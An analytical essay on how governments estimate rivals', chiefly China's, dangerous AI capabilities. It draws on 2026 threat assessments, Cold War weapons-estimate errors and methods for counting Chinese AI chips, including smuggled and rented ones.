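# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from incomplete intelligence evidence

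## What is being estimated, by whom, and from what

An intelligence estimate is an analyst's reasoned judgment, based on incomplete evidence, about something a rival has or will have. Governments have estimated rivals' missiles, bombers and warheads for decades. They now also estimate how much a rival's most advanced AI systems could help it break into computer networks, develop weapons or fight a war, and how soon. Most of the public evidence concerns China and comes from American and British bodies, so outsiders can best follow the estimates of Chinese AI.

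The systems at issue are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants. To train one, a developer has a program with billions of adjustable numbers predict what comes next in a huge body of text and other data. The program shifts the numbers slightly after each error. Further training rewards the model for completing tasks. The final numbers, called the model's weights, fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

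Compute means the processing needed to train or run a model, measured in operations (FLOP), or more loosely the chips that do it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date, and models soon lose that status. Some developers, notably Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and test these open-weight models without asking permission. Other models stay on the developer's servers. Outsiders can at most send these models questions, and developers never offer some of them to outsiders at all.

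A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent benchmark that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it; they generally got half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Scale kept the data private, making DualChem a held-out test, because a model that has seen the questions during training can score well without having the skill. The 67% measures only how many chemistry questions the model answered correctly. Estimating the chance that a novice with the model could make a nerve agent would take a lot more evidence.

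### Four different claims

Claims such as "China is close to dangerous cyber AI" circulate in Washington. In late June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* gathered several versions. A new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had just impressed people in Silicon Valley by matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which the model uses tools and takes many steps on its own. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months. Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, replied that China lacks the best chips and enough data. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought it quite possible that the Chinese have very good models they keep private.

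It looks like a quarrel, but these people are mostly talking about different things. Sacks means time, Stanford means models that outsiders can test, Hamal means inputs, and Stamos means models that no outsider has seen. None of those remarks establishes that a Chinese military unit has done anything with any of it. At least four claims hide in the original sentence:

1. The rival has a model that can do the task.
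2. Its armed forces have access to that model.
3. They have fielded it, so that real units use it in their work.
4. It changes the outcome of an operation.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and none guarantees the next. An open-weight model almost automatically satisfies claim 2, since an army can download it like anyone else. The model can be foreign, so a country may satisfy claim 2 without having built one. Claim 3 requires staff, secure networks and commanders who trust the output. Claim 4 requires the model to achieve something that the same unit could not have done without it, or not as fast or as cheaply. Axios reports that researchers can already find many of the same software flaws as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without using it. Where attackers can do the same, a very capable model might change rather little.

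To test the vague sentence against events, a forecaster has to fix the actor, the task, the success rate, the date and the source that will settle the answer. One possible version runs as follows:

> Will an open-weight model from a Chinese company, released by 30 June 2027, complete every step of a named cyber range in at least five of ten attempts, according to results that the British or American government's testing institute publishes by 31 December 2027?

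The forecasting question names a company instead of "China" because the state, the army and a firm in Hangzhou are three different actors. It replaces "dangerous" with a particular task, a multi-step attack on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. It sets the success rate at five in ten because a tool that works half the time is different from one that works once in fifty tries. A full version would also specify the elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and computing budget testers use to get the model's best performance.

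Made this precise, the question covers only claim 1, and only for models that Chinese companies give away. If neither institute tests the model, the literal answer is "no", whatever the model can do, so a careful author would add a clause that cancels the question in that case. Questions about fielding are much harder to write. One could ask whether the US government will publicly blame a Chinese military unit for an intrusion carried out mostly by an AI model. That has a clear answer, but the answer depends as much on the government's willingness to publish as on what the unit did.

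### Who can see what

Intelligence agencies have intercepted messages, human sources and classified satellite imagery. They are the only estimators with much chance of seeing inside a secret laboratory or a military network, so they are the natural source for claims 2 and 3. They publish very little of what they see, and what they do publish may be about something else. In September 2026, for example, the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, warned with the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA that China-based AI companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The warning describes a way Chinese firms acquire capability but doesn't estimate how much they have acquired.

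Two government institutes do the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US standards agency NIST. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes it as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in 2025, and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so an American document about "SI" may concern ordinary models. The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's technology ministry. Both institutes can examine some Western models before release, by agreement with the developers. With Chinese models, they mostly have to wait until a company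 publishes the weights or opens a paid service. Their evidence on claim 1 is therefore direct and repeatable, but it covers only what the Chinese developer chose to release.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimates compute from chip sales, company accounts, technical papers and satellite photographs of data centres. It also collects benchmark scores. Large data centres are hard to hide, but satellite photographs do not show what was trained in them. Think tanks such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read Chinese procurement notices, patents and military journals. These are about the best public evidence on access and fielding, but a tender shows only that an army wanted something, which may have arrived late, worked badly or never been delivered.

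The remaining estimators are AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which know their own models before anybody else does and can watch what suspicious customers try to do with them. This gives them evidence of misuse by foreign operators who use American services. They know far less about what the same operators do with a Chinese model on Chinese servers. They also sell products and lobby on export rules, so they have an interest in how large the Chinese threat looks.

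### Two official judgments

Nobody in that list can see all four claims at once. Two official statements written for the public in 2026 handle this limitation differently.

The *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) presents the U.S. intelligence agencies' collective view of threats to the country, mainly over the coming year. Congress requires the report by law. About a page of it covers AI. The agencies call China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and write that it aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030. They credit China with a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and foreign partnerships, and say it is driving adoption at scale.

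The first half of that judgment is a weak form of claim 1. It ranks China above the other competitors but doesn't specify what any Chinese model can do or how far it trails the American ones. The second half is about intent. The year 2030 is a target date, which a hurried reader can easily mistake for a forecast. Elsewhere in the assessment, the agencies clearly separate capability from intent. They write that before the 2026 war, Iran had space rockets from which it could develop a usable intercontinental missile by 2035, "should Tehran decide to do so". The AI passage has no similar sentence that dates a capability while leaving open whether the country will decide to pursue it.

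The assessment contains a version of claim 3. The agencies write that AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, but they don't say whose AI or which conflicts. They call this a significant shift in modern warfare, which comes close to claim 4. In the AI passage, they list cyber operations as something AI has the potential to influence. The separate cyber chapter names China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks and doesn't mention AI. A reader who combines the two passages to conclude that China is close to dangerous cyber AI is making an estimate that the agencies did not make.

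The agencies also don't attach a probability or a level of confidence to their ranking of China in AI. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while analytic confidence is how good the evidence behind the judgment is. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about a secret programme may both answer "50%", but a single good report should move the second person a long way and the first hardly at all. The document's format allows numbers. A few pages earlier, the agencies project that the missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they estimate al-Qa'ida's membership at 15,000 to 28,000. But missiles and members can be counted. The agencies may also have firmer AI judgments that they keep secret, since they offer policymakers further information in a classified setting.

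The previous year's edition was more specific about military use. According to the newspaper Dawn, the agencies thought it likely in March 2025 that China's army planned to use large language models to write false news stories, impersonate people and support attack networks. That judgment includes an actor, three tasks and a likelihood, but it covers only what the army planned to do, not what it had fielded. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, approve of the new edition's treatment of AI but complain that it "hedges on the most pressing threats", including cyber operations already under way. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and believe that the United States keeps underestimating its adversaries. On AI, the published ranking is too vague for anyone to show that it is too low or too high.

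The other document is *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Six agency heads, two of them American, signed it on 22 June. They expect frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence, and they add, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

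The agencies don't quite specify in their statement what is months away. Axios took it to mean that AI models would soon accelerate cyber threats dramatically. CyberScoop, a trade publication, took it to mean that hacking abilities like those of the best restricted models would become broadly available to the public within the year. Near the end of the statement, the agencies write that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, which is a much milder claim. One of these three predictions could come true without the others.

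The main forecast is a version of claim 1 that concerns frontier models in general, not a particular rival. The agencies also write that adversaries "are already using AI to move faster and more effectively". This is mostly claim 3 and partly claim 4, but the agencies name no adversary, model or case. CyberScoop notes that the statement cites no classified sources. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, describes some of the evidence available to at least one signatory. The agency was using frontier models itself, and was talking to their providers and to security vendors who had tested them. This is decent evidence of what the best available models can do, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese or Russian hackers have.

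The statement is a warning, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed estimate. An estimate is meant to be accurate, but people who issue a warning want somebody to act in time and will accept some false alarms to avoid one bad surprise. The signatories told company boards to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with outdated software, tighten access and rehearse for incidents, and they admitted that none of this advice was new. A company that follows it loses little if the forecast turns out wrong. It would be a mistake to take "months" out of that context and use it as a measurement of how close China is.

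### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton at its head. Clayton has been Director of National Intelligence since August and oversees the American estimates. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) quotes Trump describing the force's task as ensuring "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton is therefore responsible both for judging how close rivals are and for the effort to stay ahead of them. That doesn't make the judgment wrong, but it's a reason to examine the evidence more closely when the judgment also supports the force's aims.

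The Force must report to the president within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. The White House has released few details. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. That list doesn't mention an estimate of what foreign models can do, though the section on AI risks could include one. The Force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement at its first meeting, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The president's council of science advisers, led by David Sacks, the source of the six-to-nine-month figure, will carry out a separate risk study. As of early November 2026, neither group appears to have published any findings.

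The more lasting change may be in who tests the models. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* relays a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. If they get it, testers could work more closely with the people who hold secret evidence about rival models, but the public might see fewer of the test results.

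## How past estimates of foreign weapons turned out

American intelligence agencies spent more than forty years estimating Soviet weapons, and the government has since declassified many of those estimates. Historians can now compare them with what the Soviet Union actually had. Most of the documents are National Intelligence Estimates, which give the agencies' common judgment and note any agency's dissent, usually in a footnote. The worst forecast was too high by a factor of more than a hundred, while others were much too low.

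### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1948, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably finish its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, gives mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. The CIA repeated the forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union exploded its bomb five days later. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts gave the mid-1953 date again in September, three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test.

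Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, reconstructs how American analysts estimated when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Soviet security was too tight for them to follow the project directly, so they inferred its progress from what it would need. Uranium seemed to be the one ingredient they could measure. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 percent. Western governments also restricted exports of the equipment for processing it. In mid-1947, the analysts concluded that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, and assumed they would progress from there at the American pace.

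Both parts of that argument were wrong. The uranium figures came from prewar geological surveys, and by 1946 the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals that the analysts didn't know about. The American pace was a poor guide to the Soviet one because the Soviets had spies in the American project and captured German scientists, and they knew for certain that a bomb could work.

The analysts also had good evidence against their own figures. From December 1946, a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January the shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was to produce uranium metal, and the monthly shipments were enough to make perhaps 60 tons of it. Shipping papers later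 showed that some of the calcium went to the Soviet plant where the German specialists worked. The analysts noticed that the shipments implied a larger project than known Soviet ore reserves could support, but they kept their estimate of the reserves.

Steury suggests that the analysts were mostly scientists who trusted hard data and may not have been used to reports from spies. Their forecasts also became less accurate over time. In 1946, with hardly any evidence, the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. Three years of further analysis moved the forecast towards 1953, further from the actual test in 1949. The argument that China can't build the best AI models because it lacks the best chips similarly infers a limit on capability from a scarce input, so it too depends on how accurately that input has been counted.

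### Bombers and missiles

Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, checked decades of forecasts against the forces the Soviet Union eventually fielded. The first row below comes from Steury and the rest from Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. An ICBM is a missile with intercontinental range. The missile figures count launchers.

| Soviet weapon | Date of estimate | Forecast | Outcome |
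|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| Heavy bombers | 1955–57 | 700–800 | Never more than 150 |
| Refuelling tankers | 1954 | 850 by 1959 | About 70 |
| Medium bombers | 1954–57 | About 700 by 1958 | More than twice that by 1960 |
| ICBMs | December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| ICBMs | August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 in 1963–65 |
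| Medium- and intermediate-range missiles | February 1960 | 250 by mid-1961, then steady | 709 at the peak |
| ICBMs | October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| ICBMs | October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| Backfire bombers | December 1976 (Team B, an outside panel) | 500 by 1984 | 235 |

The "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s began when analysts had little information about Soviet aircraft factories. They assumed the Soviet air force wanted roughly what an American air force would want, which was hundreds of heavy bombers that could cross the world and tankers to refuel them. Soviet planners were at least as worried about the American and NATO bases around their borders, so they put their money into medium bombers and shorter-range missiles. The analysts therefore overestimated the Soviet heavy bomber force and underestimated the shorter-range forces. Photographs of the factories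 taken by U-2 spy planes helped the CIA cut the heavy bomber estimates by 1958.

By then the agencies had begun making the forecasts behind the "missile gap". From 1954 to early 1957, they had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Garthoff calls the reaction "somewhat panicked". The agencies changed the expected date to 1958 or 1959 and began forecasting hundreds of missiles.

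The Army, Navy, CIA and Air Force had much the same evidence but read it very differently. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the forecasts each had made a year earlier for mid-1961: 50 ICBMs from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force. When the Soviets paused ICBM testing for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviets were deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly suspected technical trouble. The Air Force also had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, because it was asking Congress for its own bombers and missiles.

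Satellite photographs from the summer of 1961 led US intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of the current Soviet long-range missile force that September to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Earlier estimates had ranged from "a few" to 125, according to another memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. The agencies claimed good coverage of only somewhat more than half of the most likely deployment areas, and they chose 25 as the upper end to allow for launch sites they had missed. The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50. In hindsight, Garthoff puts it at four. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* repeats a popular but mistaken story that the 1961 estimate itself counted exactly four missiles.

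In the same document, they estimated 250 to 300 operational medium-range launchers, essentially the same number as in June. Their analytic confidence rose because the new evidence gave them much better grounds for the estimate.

The agencies' next big error was about how many more ICBMs the Soviet government would order, which photographs of launch sites couldn't show. From 1963 to 1968, they counted existing Soviet ICBMs well but forecast far too few for later years. They had assumed that Soviet leaders would settle for what the 1965 estimate called "a satisfactory deterrent", even though the United States, which also wanted a deterrent, was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* adds that the estimators failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. Even the Air Force's forecast was too low this time. In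 its 1964 dissent, it expected 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs by 1970, but the actual number was 1,371.

### Team B

The low forecasts of the 1960s made critics suspicious of the CIA, with some reason. In 1976, George Bush, then head of the CIA, let an outside panel of hard-liners, which became known as Team B, write a competing estimate using the same secret data as the official estimators. Team B argued that the official estimates were complacent about Soviet aims, and that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect to have enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

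According to Garthoff, virtually all of Team B's criticisms turned out to be wrong, and the errors always overstated the danger. Besides doubling the number of Backfires, the panel exaggerated the bomber's range. It criticized the official draft for expecting the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, to remain a small programme, but the Soviets deployed none. It also predicted a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. The agencies had found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without sound. Team B considered that lack of evidence ominous, which meant that no observation could have lowered its estimate.

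The official estimators were right about the SS-16, and right to doubt that civil defence would make Soviet leaders bolder. But they made many similar mistakes. From 1977 to 1980, they overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles because some new missiles had done better in tests than expected. They estimated that Soviet military spending grew 4 to 5 percent a year after 1976, but in 1982 CIA analysts found that it had grown about 2 percent a year. Team B had denied that the civilian economy was restraining the Soviet build-up at all.

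Steven Rosen, a Harvard professor who commented on Garthoff's paper, accepted that Team B got several projections wrong but thought the exercise was useful because it made analysts consider that Soviet leaders might think about nuclear weapons differently from Americans and might consider superiority worth a lot of money. This is a fair point, since the 1960s forecasts had failed because analysts overlooked that possibility. Richard Betts of Columbia University, who also commented, regretted that the exercise ended before the two sides had properly debated their differences. The choice of members was also a problem, because a panel of people who all think the official estimate is too low can only test it in one direction.

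### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

American officials underestimated Iraq's progress towards nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Sun Journal. International inspectors later found a programme much larger and more advanced than intelligence agencies had expected. In *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*, Spring (1996) writes that the agencies had missed major parts of the programme and that companies in many countries, including Germany and the United States, had supplied it. He also claims that Iraq was months from a bomb, not years as the agencies had thought. That claim deserves some caution, because Spring was campaigning for missile defence at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

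In October 2002 the agencies made the opposite error and overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. GPO's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a later presidential commission's report, says they judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, could assemble a device by the end of the decade, and had biological weapons. They also judged that it had chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that American-led inspectors searched the country after the invasion and that their findings contradicted these judgments.

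The commission blamed poor collection, bad analysis and, as Salon (2005) summarised it, a failure to make clear how much of the estimate was assumption. The Senate's intelligence committee had similarly found that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (quoted in Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Laurence Silberman, who co-chaired the commission, thought the agencies had relied on presumptions formed by what they saw in 1991. They expected to find a weapons programme because they had missed a real one before.

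The shock of 1991 is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't account for the timing. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the published American assessments were fairly reasonable until 2002. Early that year, eleven years after the shock, the agencies still agreed that they had no direct evidence of remaining chemical or biological weapons, only a judgment that some stocks might exist. The new factor by October was that the government was heading for war.

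### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it, as Russia admitted in 1992. The public record has no forecast for this case as definite as the missile numbers, so nobody can say how far off the agencies were. In *Nuclear Blindness*, Davis (1999) argues that Western governments largely stopped paying attention to the subject after the United States gave up its own programme in 1969. Soviet leaders made the opposite mistake. According to Davis, they did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to disarm, and they regarded the treaty as worthless.

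Koblentz (2009) argues that a more attentive government would have struggled too. Much of the equipment and knowledge is also used in medicine, industry and defence against disease. Governments that break the treaty work hard to deceive outsiders, and an offensive programme has few signs that are easy to detect. A satellite can find an ICBM complex by its shape, but a weapons laboratory may look like any other laboratory from above. Koblentz still thinks American intelligence on the Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes was better than its reputation.

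A weapons program that leaves only small traces can still be detected. One well-placed engineer was enough to reveal the calcium from Bitterfeld, a small trace of the Soviet bomb. But such evidence comes from people and paperwork, and it tends to come in fragments that an analyst can explain away. AI models leave even less to photograph than weapons do, because the finished product is a file.

### The 1995 missile estimate

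In November 1995, the agencies judged that no country other than the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the contiguous 48 states or Canada within 15 years. Republicans in Congress, who wanted a national missile defence, were furious. Spring objected that the estimate left out Alaska and Hawaii, which might be within range of a North Korean missile then in development in three to five years. He also thought the agencies gave too little weight to foreign help and to how easily a country could turn a space rocket into a weapon.

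In July 1998, a commission set up by Congress and led by Donald Rumsfeld concluded that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and that Washington might not know about the decision for several of those years. Six weeks later, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in a failed attempt to launch a satellite. The third stage surprised American analysts, and the launch made the commission's warning seem much more credible.

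Yet the 15 years ended in 2010 without any such missile. The missile that worried Spring first flew in 2006 and failed almost immediately, and North Korea first tested an ICBM in 2017. The agencies were right on the question they had set themselves, though they had made it easier by leaving out two states. The commission's forecast is nearly impossible to score because its five years start from a decision that outsiders might not see.

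### Why analysts leaned towards the worst case

Garthoff thinks the errors shared a source in how the agencies understood their job. Nobody directly asked whether American policy should deal with the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. That was a choice for policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by hedging towards "the most plausible worst-case threat". They considered this prudent because an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying more protection than the country needed.

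The defence has merit, because a government can sensibly spend money preparing for a threat it thinks will probably never appear. If being caught unprepared would cost a hundred times as much as preparing, and preparation works, then preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the threat is above 1 percent.

But this is an argument about what to buy, and the analysts let it affect their estimates. If an analyst, to be safe, describes a threat with a 5 percent probability as likely, and the minister who reads the estimate then adds a safety margin, the country has allowed for the same risk twice without anyone knowing. It would be better to report the 5 percent and let the minister decide whether to plan for the worse case.

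Garthoff also objects that the analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed, when Soviet leaders were partly reacting to American forces, which the United States had built partly in answer to its own estimates. Moscow exaggerated the threat it faced too. In 1981, Soviet intelligence went on alert for a surprise Western nuclear attack, and the alarm peaked in late 1983. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American rush to build ICBMs helped bring about sooner a world in which a president has minutes to respond to a warning. The Soviets were building ICBMs anyway, so it's hard to say how much difference the rush made. Still, if overestimates have any such effect, their harm goes beyond the money spent on extra precautions.

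The estimators could also overestimate without anyone choosing a worst case. In 1982, CIA analysts noticed that the agencies kept forecasting too much modernisation of Soviet strategic forces, even at the low end of their ranges. The forecast for each weapon looked reasonable, but together the forecasts implied a huge increase in spending that the Soviet Union was very unlikely to make. The analysts couldn't tell which programmes Moscow would cut, so for years they had no agreed way to lower any single forecast. By 1986 they had a statistical method that would have lowered the total, but the agencies rejected a footnote explaining the problem and kept overestimating.

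### The estimates nobody remembers

These cases are famous because the errors were large and people argued about them. They are therefore a biased sample, so nobody can use them to estimate how often the agencies were wrong.

Garthoff lists several mistakes from the 1950s that caused no dispute at the time. The agencies overestimated Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers and all-weather fighters, and underestimated military spending and uranium production. Their estimates of military manpower were too low early in the decade and too high later. But in March 1963, they correctly expected the medium- and intermediate-range missile force to level off at 700 to 750 launchers; it reached 709. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced in 1960 that he had about 3.6 million men under arms, the American estimate was above 4.3 million. The CIA made the military services justify their figures,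 found that in many cases they couldn't, and concluded that Khrushchev was substantially correct. More recently, the commission that condemned the Iraq estimate praised the agencies' work on Libya's weapons programmes.

Garthoff concludes that American intelligence generally overstated the Soviet threat, with the ICBM forecasts of 1963 to 1968 as the main exception. He also finds that its counts of existing Soviet forces were mostly accurate from the early 1960s, once it had satellites. He criticizes the CIA less than the military services. As a former CIA employee he might be expected to favor it, but the dissents he quotes largely support his judgment.

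His verdict comes mainly from bombers, missiles and other things that a camera could eventually count. Outsiders had much less to count with the first Soviet bomb, the Soviet germ programme and Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and they underestimated all three. But scarce evidence doesn't always lead to underestimates, because Iraq in 2002 was just as hard to observe and the agencies overestimated what it had. An analyst who lowered every estimate because of the missile gap would have done worse on the three programmes that outsiders underestimated.

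## Estimating computing power from chips, buildings and electricity

American analysts became good at counting Soviet missiles once satellites could photograph the launch sites. Satellites can't photograph AI chips, which are small and sit indoors. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which only a few companies can make and which together use as much electricity as a large town. An analyst can estimate the number of chips both by tracking them from factory to buyer and by finding the buildings that house them, then compare the two estimates.

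Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Huawei's new Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 and Nvidia's B200 as about two and a half. The conversion doesn't account for memory, the links between chips, or software, so chips count at full value even if a company can't train a model on them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

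### Chips made and imported

Analysts estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing its reported revenue by estimated prices. This works well for the world total but badly for single countries. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a reprinted Financial Times story, notes that the $104 billion Nvidia booked through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025 includes some of its revenue from Taiwan and China. Customs records are a better guide to where chips end up. Using these records and domestic production figures, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

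Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and analysts estimate its output from the parts it can get. Each chip needs logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and memory to feed them, preferably a fast stacked kind called HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, which makes the dies, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. In the report's baseline, Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000 a month. But China makes very little HBM, so Huawei can't make the many millions of chips that an analyst would predict from dies alone.

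Epoch therefore works out Huawei's production by counting the memory available for its chips. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026: 750,000 with slower memory, 430,000 with stockpiled or previously smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, that figure reaches only 6%.

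Epoch's total of 1.5 million chips matches the number Huawei reportedly expects to ship, but the two figures are only partly independent because half of Epoch's total comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* implies an average of about $8,000 a chip if Huawei sells all 1.5 million, while Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the best model. The difference may arise because most of the chips are cheaper models and Huawei installs some in its own data centres, but the count could also be too high.

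American officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate, and Epoch now thinks Huawei did make that many. A likely reason for the higher output is that Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American export controls on them took effect. Analysts had undercounted Soviet uranium in much the same way. This time the undercount did not change the broader conclusion that Huawei is far behind Nvidia, since the Council calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

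### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips they had brought in by the end of 2025.

One way to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China starts with those that prosecutors or journalists say went missing elsewhere. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of them. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and Megaspeed denies sending chips to China. Epoch discounts the total for false allegations and for chips that never arrived,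 then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that outsiders detect about a quarter of the trade, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The other method starts from the black market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by each seller's annual sales, which could be 200 chips or 12,000. The result is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Averaging the two methods, with more weight on the first, gives 660,000 and a narrower range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Journalists supplied much of the evidence for both, so I think the combined range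 is somewhat too narrow.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. All three estimates overlap substantially, but their agreement is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's earlier *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimated that smugglers had probably moved tens of thousands of chips in 2024, but Epoch now estimates 169,000 for that year.

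Trade statistics provide a rough check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such gaps can also have innocent causes. For example, the two customs services may record different trading partners if a Malaysian server reaches China through Hong Kong.

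### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal until recently. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thinks rented chips could make up a quarter of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the share were a quarter, an estimate of the capacity inside China would have to be raised by a third to include rented chips.

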